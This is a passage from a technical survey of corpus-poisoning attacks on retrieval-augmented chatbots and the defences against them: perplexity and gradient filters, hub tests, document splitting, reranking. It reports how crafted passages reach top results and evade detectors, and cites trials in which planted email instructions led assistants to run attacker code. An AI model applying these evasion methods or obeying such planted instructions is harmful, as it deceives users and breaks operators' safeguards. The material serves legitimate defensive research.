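Replacing the correct year with a false one would change a passage's perplexity by too little to stand out from the ordinary variation between passages. If the false year is the more likely one, the perplexity falls. A readability filter is even less likely to catch the change, since the altered sentence is exactly as clear as the original.

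Some false documents rank highly without any crafted text. Zhang and colleagues added 20 articles from a public collection of misinformation to MS MARCO. Unaltered, the articles appeared in the top ten for 8.5% of questions about their topics on Contriever and for 18% on two other retrievers. Adding optimised text raised the figures to between 39% and 48.5%. A filter might catch the altered versions because of the added text, but the original articles are ordinary prose by human writers, and a filter that removed them for their style would also remove real news.

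Fact-checking systems should be harder to mislead, because they retrieve several sources and the reliable ones usually outnumber the planted ones. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacked such systems under rules that prohibited unreadable text and hidden instructions. The attacker could not use the retriever or the fact-checking model, so a language model wrote a passage arguing for the wrong verdict, tested it on a stand-in fact-checker and revised it if it failed.

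The attack reversed the system's verdict for 86% of claims on average, across four datasets, four retrievers and 11 language models. The claims concerned general knowledge, medicine, science and climate change, and the researchers counted only complete reversals, not cases where the system became unsure. The attack was less successful when true evidence was plentiful. In a test with ten retrieved passages and Llama 3.3 70B as the fact-checker, one planted passage reversed 43–58% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and five reversed 73–85%.

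Wu and colleagues also tried several defences, including statistical detection, misinformation classifiers and language models that compare the retrieved sources, but the attack's success rate stayed high. This attack is a more serious problem for search than gibberish is. The passage addresses the query and a person might choose it too, so retrieving it is not an obvious mistake. Vector length and central positions, the earlier explanations, are not needed to explain why it is retrieved.

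Passages like these can contain some unusual text. Wu and colleagues add search phrases to theirs to aid retrieval, and the PoisonedRAG passages from the last section have a similar addition. A perplexity filter can sometimes catch the added text, which may be why Cheng and colleagues' filters caught many of the PoisonedRAG passages. If an attacker can write a convincing passage without the addition, the filter has no unusual text to detect.

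### What the filters leave undetected

Perplexity and readability filters partly complement each other. Perplexity takes little compute, even for a whole collection, and works well against random-looking tokens. A readability check requires a call to a larger model for each passage, but it can catch repetitive or ungrammatical text that perplexity misses. An operator could therefore filter by perplexity first and check readability only for passages that appear in search results. However, the false positives from both filters would add up. A table of product codes may be unpredictable to a language model and score badly on readability, even though it is exactly what the user wants.

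Both filters also assess a passage without using the query. A rambling paragraph about Netflix may be harmless on a fan's website and suspicious only as the top result for a question about prices. A model given both the query and the passage could check whether they match. Li and Lupart's study ran a similar test, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each adversarial document answered the query. Depending on the dataset, it classified 94–99% of the documents from their lower-perplexity method as not answering it.

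That is much better than perplexity filtering did on the same kind of text, but the study does not report how often the model would reject legitimate results. Many legitimate results would probably fail such a strict test, because a useful passage often contains only part of an answer. The check would also accept ADMIT's passages, which do answer the question. To reject those, a system has to determine which of its sources are accurate.

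## Detectors that examine what makes a passage retrievable

Perplexity and readability filters measure properties of a passage's text, not why it ranks high. An adversarial passage ranks high for a specific reason, such as a few words to which the retriever is unusually sensitive, a long vector, or a position close to many unrelated queries. A detector can check for these causes directly, even in fluent text. Such detectors also test the geometric explanation, because a filter for long vectors, for example, should work only on retrievers that rank crafted passages high because their vectors are long.

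### Improbable words that affect the score

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, describe a filter that combines the retriever's gradients with a language model. For each retrieved document $a$ and query $q$, GMTP measures how sensitive the similarity score is to each token's vector $v_t$:

$$g_t = \|\nabla_{v_t}\, s(q, a)\|$$

HotFlip uses the same gradients to choose its words. GMTP hides up to ten tokens with the largest gradients, one at a time, and BERT estimates each one's probability from the words on both sides. A document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities, and the filter removes the document if its score is below a tenth of the average for 1,000 relevant documents. With DPR on Natural Questions, relevant documents averaged 22.5%, which put the threshold at about 2.3%, and poisoned documents averaged at most 0.03%.

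Because GMTP ignores most of the document, normal prose around the crafted words cannot hide them as it can from a perplexity filter that averages over the whole text. Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with such a filter, based on GPT-2, on the documents that reached the top ten. Both removed nearly all the documents from PoisonedRAG and from Phantom, an attack on queries that contain a chosen word. (PoisonedRAG has one version that uses HotFlip and another that copies the question, which may be why Cheng and colleagues' perplexity filters missed many more of its passages.)

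The difference appeared on the more natural text from Zhang and colleagues' readable attack:

| Retriever | Collection | Removed by perplexity | Removed by GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Natural Questions | 54.8% | 100% |
| DPR | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 100% |
| DPR | MS MARCO | 21.0% | 100% |
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 86.7% | 100% |
| Contriever | HotpotQA | 66.5% | 96.7% |
| Contriever | MS MARCO | 2.1% | 100% |

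These percentages come from very few texts. Kim and colleagues made five documents for a single trigger word, "iPhone", and counted a document again each time a query retrieved it. Their published example includes the claim that Steven Spielberg created the iPhone, so a "natural" text can still have strange content. They suggest that even an attack that favours natural text needs some improbable words to reach high similarity.

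GMTP's false-positive rate was 4–5% with no attack and 2–4% during one. With no attack, GMTP lowered nDCG@10, which rewards ranking relevant passages near the top, by 23–33% on MS MARCO. On the other two collections, the effect ranged from a 14% improvement to a 16% loss. Removing 5% of documents at random should lower nDCG@10 by only about 5%, so GMTP probably removed relevant documents far more often than others on MS MARCO.

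Kim and colleagues note that relevant documents can contain rare but important words. A passage about Dell Curry's retirement may rank first because of his name, but BERT could easily fail to predict "Dell" from the rest of the sentence. GMTP would then treat the name as a sign of tampering, even though it is the best evidence that the passage is relevant. The perplexity filter had almost no effect on nDCG@10, so GMTP is worth the risk of losing relevant passages mainly when the text would get past a perplexity filter.

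The results also bear on whether the odd words in adversarial passages contribute to their scores. BERT gave high-gradient tokens an average probability below 15% in poisoned documents and above 40% in most other documents. The retriever is therefore sensitive to the odd words. But a large gradient shows only that changing a word would change the score, not that the word raised it.

### Vectors that are too long

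A norm filter removes passages whose vectors exceed a set length. Kim and colleagues used one for comparison, and on Contriever it removed 95–100% of the poisoned documents from all three attacks. These included the more natural text, so at least some readable passages also had long vectors. On DPR, which also uses the dot product, the filter removed at most 13%. In a few tests, it increased the number of poisoned documents in the top ten by removing legitimate ones. Vector length is therefore a useful warning sign on Contriever but not on every dot-product retriever.

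The threshold for Contriever was also low enough to catch many legitimate documents. On HotpotQA, the filter lowered nDCG@10 from 0.589 to 0.373 with no attack. Capping long vectors, as Zhong and colleagues did, also relies on vector length but seems gentler, since a capped passage can still appear in the results.

### Passages that match too many queries

An attacker who targets many queries with one passage is trying to create a hub. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, test for this before a document enters the collection. The operator keeps $M$ sample queries and records the similarity $\tau_j$ of the tenth-best result for each query $q_j$. A new document $d$ would enter that query's top ten if its similarity were higher. Its hub score is the share of sample queries for which this would happen:

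$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\, d \cdot q_j > \tau_j \,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Documents above a threshold go into quarantine for review.

The main experiment used 5,571 sample queries and 100,000 documents on finance and medicine, with BGE as the retriever. On average, a document is in the top ten for only about 0.56 queries. Pathak and Sharma set the threshold to flag 1% of a random sample of legitimate documents. The resulting threshold was 0.0007 of the sample queries, or about four queries.

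The test caught every vector placed directly where it would be retrieved for queries of all kinds. Text is harder for both the attacker and the detector, because HotFlip can only produce text whose vector approximates the best one. The test caught an average of 91% of HotFlip's texts over five runs, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and a low of 79%.

The false positive rate depended heavily on the kind of document. The test flagged 1.1% of definitions and overviews, 1.2% of random documents and none of 1,500 passages from Simple English Wikipedia, so general writing alone evidently does not trigger it. But it flagged 86% of natural hubs, the 1,000 legitimate documents that appeared in the results for the most queries. On a second collection of general web text, it flagged 94% of natural hubs.

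The natural hubs were the top 1% of the collection, so the flagged hubs amount to 0.86% of all documents, which is most of the 1.2% flagged among randomly chosen documents. The false positives are therefore concentrated among the documents that users see most often. This was partly inevitable, because Pathak and Sharma identified the natural hubs by almost the same count that the test uses. They propose also checking where a flagged document came from, but do not test the two checks together. Checking the source alone would be impractical, because a rule that rejected every unknown source would have a 1% false-positive rate only if the operator already trusted the sources of 99% of legitimate documents.

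The test does not cover an attack on a single query. If the attacker's passage affects only that query, its hub score is at most 1/5,571, or 0.00018, and it is zero if the query is not in the sample. That is well below the threshold, even if the passage ranks first. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on known queries, which put a passage in first place for each query, could therefore go undetected. An attacker could also evade the test by using several passages that each affect only a few queries.

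Queries on one subject fall in between. Separate thresholds for each subject caught 85% of HotFlip's text, compared with 91% for the single threshold. Pathak and Sharma had suspected that separate thresholds would add nothing, even though a passage could attract most queries about, say, mortgages and few others. They attribute this to the narrow cone. On most of their retrievers, the average query on a subject points in nearly the same direction as the average query overall, so a passage that attracts one subject's queries tends to attract others too.

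This supports the idea that crafted passages exploit central positions, but the test caught only 58% of vectors aimed at one subject on a large version of E5, whose embeddings formed the narrowest cone of the five retrievers compared. An effective hub could also go undetected in a small, isolated subject area, such as the COVID-19 collection, which has 50 queries.

The hub test took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document, or about 3%. The alternative is to scan the whole collection periodically, which leaves new passages unchecked in the search results until the next scan. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes such a scanner, which also checks whether the queries that retrieve a passage are spread over unrelated topics. The scanner found 90% of crafted hubs when it flagged 0.2% of the collection, and all of them when it flagged 0.4%. On a collection the size of MS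 MARCO, those shares would be about 18,000 and 35,000 passages.

### Splitting and masking

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that try to weaken crafted text without first identifying it as an attack. One of them, RAGPart, divides each document into parts, usually five, and embeds each part separately. It then averages the vectors for every group of three parts. Five parts give ten groups, so the system runs ten searches and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

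This relies on part of a normal document having a vector similar to the whole, which Contriever's training on random stretches of text encourages. Crafted text in one part has less influence after averaging. Suppose a document needs a dot product of 1.0 to reach the results, and its crafted part scores 2.0 while the other four score 0.2 each. A group that includes the crafted part scores

$$\frac{2.0 + 0.2 + 0.2}{3} = 0.8$$

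and the document fails in all ten searches. If the crafted part's vector were three times as long, the group would score about 2.1, and the document would succeed in the six searches that include that part. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider such long vectors hard to produce and easy to detect. The attacks on Contriever suggest that producing them is not so hard, at least on that retriever.

RAGMask works on the search results instead. It hides each short stretch of a document in turn and measures how much the similarity to the query falls. It then deletes the stretches that caused a large fall when hidden and ranks the documents again. This tests what raises the score more directly than GMTP's gradients do, but hiding the words that make a good answer relevant also lowers its score.

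The researchers tested both defences against HotFlip, copies of the query and a new attack in which a language model learns to paraphrase irrelevant documents so that the retriever returns them. The paraphrases had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 74 on Natural Questions, about half that of clean documents, so an ordinary perplexity filter would miss them. In the table, "useful results" is the share of queries that retrieved at least one relevant document, and "attack" is the paraphrase attack's success rate. Each cell gives the figures for no defence, RAGPart and RAGMask.

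| Retriever, on Natural Questions | Useful results | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% / 54% / 69% | 91% / 6% / 8% |
| ANCE | 55% / 18% / 35% | 79% / 3% / 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% / 76% / 80% | 81% / 7% / 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% / 49% / 59% | 70% / 5% / 7% |

Both defences stopped most of the attacks, including the version of HotFlip that scatters its words through the document. When the researchers gave HotFlip more steps against multilingual E5, its success rate rose from 16% to 90% without a defence but stayed at 6% or less with either one. But on ANCE, RAGPart lost two-thirds of the useful results. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the losses as small, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

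The RAGMask columns may not describe the same setting, because the paper lists different mask lengths for useful results and attacks. A separate test on finance questions varied the settings together. A strict version cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 7% and useful results from 74% to 66%. A more lenient version kept useful results at 73%, but the attack succeeded 28% of the time.

RAGPart needs ten stored vectors per document, or about 27 million for the Natural Questions collection. RAGMask does most of its computation during the search. If it hides ten tokens at a time in each of 20 documents of 100 tokens, the encoder must run 200 more times per query. Neither method can be expected to remove a relevant but false answer, as Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge, because the retriever has no information about which answer is true.

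### Scores that depend on fragile matches

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, start from the idea that a crafted passage may owe its rank to a few matches that small disturbances can break. Their method hides random tokens and switches off random parts of the encoder, usually 20 times for each passage. Each time, it computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small set of the retriever's own parameters. If $g_1, \ldots, g_R$ are these gradients, their consistency is approximately

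$$\frac{\left\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \|g_r\|^2}}$$

Identical gradients give 1. Two gradients of equal length give 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. ProGRank lowers a passage's score if its gradients are inconsistent or if some are far from the average. The penalty is larger for passages with high scores, since only these can reach the top results.

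Yin and colleagues tested the effect on chatbots that used the top five passages. They used a language model to check whether each answer matched the one the attacker wanted. They compared ProGRank with GMTP and with GRADA, which reranks passages using a graph of the results. The figures are averages over three attacks.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
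| None | 91.2% | 75.6% | 89.1% | – |
| GRADA | 8.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2.1% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 14.6 |
| ProGRank | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7 |

Measuring attack success by searching the chatbot's text for the attacker's answer gave similar results for ProGRank, with average attack success rates of 0–3%. But each query had only 50 clean passages plus the poisoned ones. A search engine could apply ProGRank to a shortlist of similar size, but these experiments do not show how well it would work on the top results from millions of passages. ProGRank also takes nearly five seconds per query, which would be slow for ordinary search.

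The comparison may be unfair to GMTP because Yin and colleagues list a threshold multiplier of 1.0. Kim and colleagues used 0.1 and warn that using the full average as the threshold removes too many relevant documents. GMTP's speed is also uncertain, since Kim and colleagues found it about 20% faster than a perplexity filter.

When there was no attack, ProGRank had mixed effects on the chatbot's answers. Word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, while exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. The Natural Questions result varied a great deal between tests, so the improvement may be due to chance.

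### When the attacker knows the detector

An adaptive attack usually sacrifices some similarity to avoid detection, and with a norm filter that sacrifice can be large. When Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted GASLITE to get past a norm filter on a version of Contriever, its success rate at $k = 10$ was only 9.6%, though older attacks had a rate of about zero against the same filter. The filter is therefore worth using on Contriever even though an attacker can get past it. Avoiding a perplexity filter on E5 reduced GASLITE's success much less.

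Pathak and Sharma tested an attacker who knew about the hub test but not its sample queries, and who tried to attract one subject's queries while avoiding the rest. The test caught every vector that reached the top ten for 59% of the subject's queries, 92.5% of those that did so for 25%, and 36% of those that did so for 7%, a level at which the attack had largely failed. An attacker therefore has to reach fewer queries to avoid detection, although this experiment placed vectors directly rather than producing them from text. HotFlip's text was aimed at one of these adapted vectors, so the 91% detection rate also reflects some adaptation to the test.

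Yin and colleagues report that attacks designed to evade ProGRank made the chatbot give the attacker's answer to 2–3% of questions on average. They say little about how these attacks worked, so it is hard to know whether a stronger attack would succeed more often.

GMTP, RAGPart and RAGMask have not been tested against attacks designed to evade them. Zhang and colleagues optimised their text for readability, and the paraphrase attack was optimised for similarity on an undefended retriever. The closest evidence that such an attack could work on GMTP is a test in which Kim and colleagues reduced the number of optimised tokens in PoisonedRAG's documents. With five tokens, GMTP still removed at least 96% of the documents that DPR retrieved. With one, it removed 50–70%. DPR retrieved far fewer of the one-token documents, but some still ranked highly because their false text was relevant to the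 question. Kim and colleagues did not test documents without any optimised tokens, and they expect that GMTP may struggle to detect them.

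## Trials on running systems and evidence from deployment

Researchers tested most of the attacks and detectors described so far on a retriever with a fixed collection and a list of prepared queries. A working product also splits documents into pieces, receives unexpected questions and often passes the results to a language model. Any of these differences could break an attack that works in the laboratory.

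### A chatbot that searches the Harry Potter books

Ben-Tov and Sharif tried their attack, GASLITE, on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that can search a user's own documents. They kept its default settings, which use MiniLM as the retriever, and chose GPT-4o-mini as the language model. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books, with ten crafted passages inserted at random positions in the first book. Each passage began with a claim that Harry is a self-absorbed hero who doesn't deserve his fame and ended with tokens generated by GASLITE.

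The researchers reused, unchanged, the passages they had optimised in the earlier experiments for web queries about Harry Potter. OpenWebUI split the books in its own way, and the pieces often mixed a crafted passage with text from the novel. GPT-4 wrote 20 test questions about how the books portray Harry, such as whether he is egotistic. For each question, OpenWebUI gave the language model the top three pieces.

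| Text added to the books | Message in the top three | Negative answers about Harry |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| The message alone | 5% | 0% |
| The message with optimised tokens | 65% | 35% |

With only 20 questions, the true retrieval rate could be between about 43% and 82%. But without the optimised tokens, the message reached the top three for just one question, so the tokens clearly raised the rate.

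MiniLM was one of the hardest retrievers to attack in the laboratory, but the attack probably did better here because seven novels contain far fewer passages than a web collection, and few of those passages directly discuss whether the hero is egotistic. The chatbot gave negative answers about half as often as it retrieved the message. In the published example, it repeated the "self-absorbed hero" line but added that readers' opinions vary.

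### An invented phone among real ones

In a second trial, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the attack against more competition. They used a language model to write 150 questions that someone buying a phone might ask, and added 200 passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. The added passages promoted real brands and included advertising copy and direct answers to such questions. They then used half of the questions to make ten passages for an invented brand, and tested those passages on the other half with E5 as the retriever.

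The invented brand reached the top ten for 76.2% of the held-out questions, while ten copies of the same advertisement without optimised tokens never did. The iPhone, whose keywords appear in about 115,000 passages, was in the top ten for 77.5% of questions before the attack and 75.0% after it. The test questions may have been easier to rank for than real searches, since a language model wrote them together with the half used by the attacker. The advertisement describes a phone that deletes your most important photos, so the trial measured visibility rather than persuasion.

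The researchers staged both trials, using their own copy of OpenWebUI and their own search index. The results show that such systems are vulnerable, but not that anyone has attacked one in this way.

### Planted instructions in documents and email

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, published in January 2026, covers a wider range of systems and studies indirect prompt injection, in which retrieved text contains hidden instructions. The researchers tested one embedding model on 11 public collections, planting one document for each of 100 queries per collection. They also tested eight models on the finance collection, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba.

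The instructions alone never reached the top five. With a short optimised string added, they reached it for nearly every query on seven collections, and for more than 80% in the stronger tests on MS MARCO and ArguAna. All eight models were highly vulnerable on the finance collection, so newer or larger models offered no clear protection. The attacker knew the exact wording of each query, which is the easiest case, but rephrasing the query reduced success by less than 10% on most collections.

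The size of the collection had no visible effect on the attack's success, but questions with many good answers were harder to attack. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the query when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

The researchers also built email assistants that searched real messages from the Enron email archive. The assistants often reworded a question before searching, but the planted email still reached the top five in at least 98% of searches. An assistant based on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 2–4% of trials when it worked alone, but in 72–80% when several agents shared the task. The researchers did not test rerankers, searches that combine dense retrieval with word matching, or any real deployments.

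### Documented incidents

None of the studies discussed here documents a public service retrieving unreadable text, whether through an attack or by accident. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* cites EchoLeak as a real-world incident in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user, but it does not say that the email's text was unreadable. The closest evidence of accidental retrieval is the natural hubs that Pathak and Sharma found, but these were legitimate documents in research collections.

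The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that deployed systems rarely retrieve unreadable text. OpenWebUI's interface did not show the planted text in the Harry Potter trial, so a user would have noticed only an odd answer. Attackers may also have little reason to use gibberish when readable text works.

### Splitting and reranking

Splitting a document can separate the words that make it similar to a query. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three existing attacks on chatbots with and without document splitting and a reranker. The chatbots gave the attacker's answer for 84–96% of questions without these stages and for 12–37% with both, but the main comparison does not show how much each stage contributed.

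When the researchers cut documents into pieces of 128 characters (about 20 words), the best piece typically kept only about a third of the document's similarity to the query. A 50-token adversarial passage would not usually fit in one. OpenWebUI's pieces were evidently long enough for many of the planted passages to survive.

The drop is surprisingly large, though. One of the three attacks was the version of PoisonedRAG that copies the question into its false answer. It succeeded only 12–17% of the time, even though a short piece containing the question should still be very similar to that question, and a reranker should favour a direct answer. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed for the whole pipeline succeeded 89–96% of the time.

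Rerankers had a much smaller effect in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026). *SilentRetrieval* tested fluent documents, each made for one known query, in a collection of 361,000 passages, with Contriever as the dense retriever.

| Search pipeline | Planted document in the top ten | Chatbot gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Dense retrieval and BM25 | 79.2% | 52.3% |
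| Dense retrieval and a reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| All three | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Larger rerankers cut the 73.2% to about 68–69%. But when the attack also took the smaller reranker into account, the figure rose to 79.4%.

Gibberish optimised only for the dense retriever should do worse, because a reranker is a different network and such text rarely works on a second one. Nie and colleagues found some support for this when they optimised their own attack only for similarity and it succeeded just 14–15% of the time in the full pipeline. But an attacker with access to the reranker can optimise gibberish for it too, as Song and colleagues showed with Birch.

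### Combining dense search with word matching

Many products use hybrid search, which combines a dense ranking with one from BM25, and gibberish made for Contriever failed on BM25. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage the score

$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{dense}}(p)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{BM25}}(p)}$$

where $r$ is the passage's rank on each list, and a passage missing from a list gets nothing for it. Suppose gibberish ranks first on the dense list and is missing from the other. It scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A genuine passage ranked 40th on both lists scores 0.020 and beats it, as would any passage in the top 61 of both. The gibberish therefore misses the top ten if there are at least ten such passages, which is more likely for a common topic than an obscure one.

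In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of fluent documents among 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. Dense search ranked both documents in the top five in 38% of 50 trials, while hybrid search never did. This measure may overstate how well hybrid search protects against the attack, because one document could still have appeared without the other. Dense search retrieved at least one of them in 72% of trials, but Thornton does not give that figure for hybrid search.

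In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. The same happened in a sample of forum posts when the attack targeted both kinds of search.

BM25 can help an attacker who repeats the query in planted documents. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined BM25 with an older, non-neural method of comparing meanings. For each query, they planted five documents that contained it. At least one of the five reached the top ten for 91% of queries in a nutrition and medicine collection and 100% in a collection of scientific claims.

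The attacker may not need the query's exact wording. On the longer scientific claims, documents containing two randomly chosen words from the query reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. Documents containing four words, about 40% of the query's significant words, did so 89.5% of the time.

### Removing duplicates and checking sources

None of these studies tests duplicate removal, but Sung and colleagues tried a related method that reranks results to make them more varied. It did not change how often planted documents appeared. The method always keeps the most relevant result, so a planted document in first place stays there.

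The results with fewer planted documents suggest that removing four of the five as duplicates would do little to keep the attacker out, but would leave more room for genuine results. A single planted document still reached the top ten for 89–100% of queries in hybrid search. On the scientific claims, nDCG@10 was 0.465 with no attack, 0.328 with one planted document and 0.183 with five.

There is less evidence on source checks, because Pathak and Sharma did not try them together with their hub test. Human review before publication could catch much of the gibberish. Qian asked ten people with experience in language-processing research to rate 600 documents, and they flagged as suspicious 83.3% of those made with Zhong and colleagues' method, 14.7% of Qian's fluent ones and 7.3% of genuine documents. Reviewers on an edited site would therefore probably notice the basketball passage, but a web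 crawler has no reviewers.

### When the retriever's weights are secret

OpenWebUI uses a public retriever by default, so an attacker can obtain the retriever's weights. Many companies use commercial embedding services that keep their weights private, but an attacker can still try text made for a public retriever on them. Gibberish made to rank for a broad range of queries almost never worked on a retriever other than the one it was made for, but text made for one known query transfers better. Qian's documents, made for Contriever, reached the top ten for 57–73% of queries on five other systems, including two commercial ones.

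In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, strings optimised on OpenAI's model reached the top five for an average of 74% of finance queries across the eight models. Transfer between models was uneven, and strings optimised on the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. These attacks were easier than the earlier gibberish attacks because each targeted a single query. Qian's documents also started from genuine passages on the right subject.

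An attacker may not need the model's weights. The original attacks in the January 2026 study used only the embeddings that a service returns. *TROPT* (2026) also describes an attack on commercial models that works without the weights. In its experiments, ten passages planted in a collection of 8 million appeared in the results for most queries about Harry Potter.

Keeping the choice of model secret may therefore help more than keeping its weights secret. Thornton ran a small test of this on 156,777 technical documents from a network security company. Planted documents made for another collection and embedding model failed in all three scenarios, while those made with the correct model ranked first or second every time.

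### Whether the language model believes the text

A planted document can reach the language model without changing its answer. Qian's planted documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, but the chatbot gave the attacker's answer for only 49–58%, depending on the language model. The choice of model can matter a great deal. When Thornton placed planted documents directly in the prompts of five models, GPT-5.3 repeated the attacker's instructions in 47% of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 93%.

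A system can also answer the question from each passage separately and take a majority vote. In Qian's tests, this cut the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. Adding BM25 and a reranker lowered the rate to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long. These tests used only one planted document per question. When Sung and colleagues planted five, an average of four to five reached the top ten in hybrid search, so an attacker who adds enough documents could win the vote.
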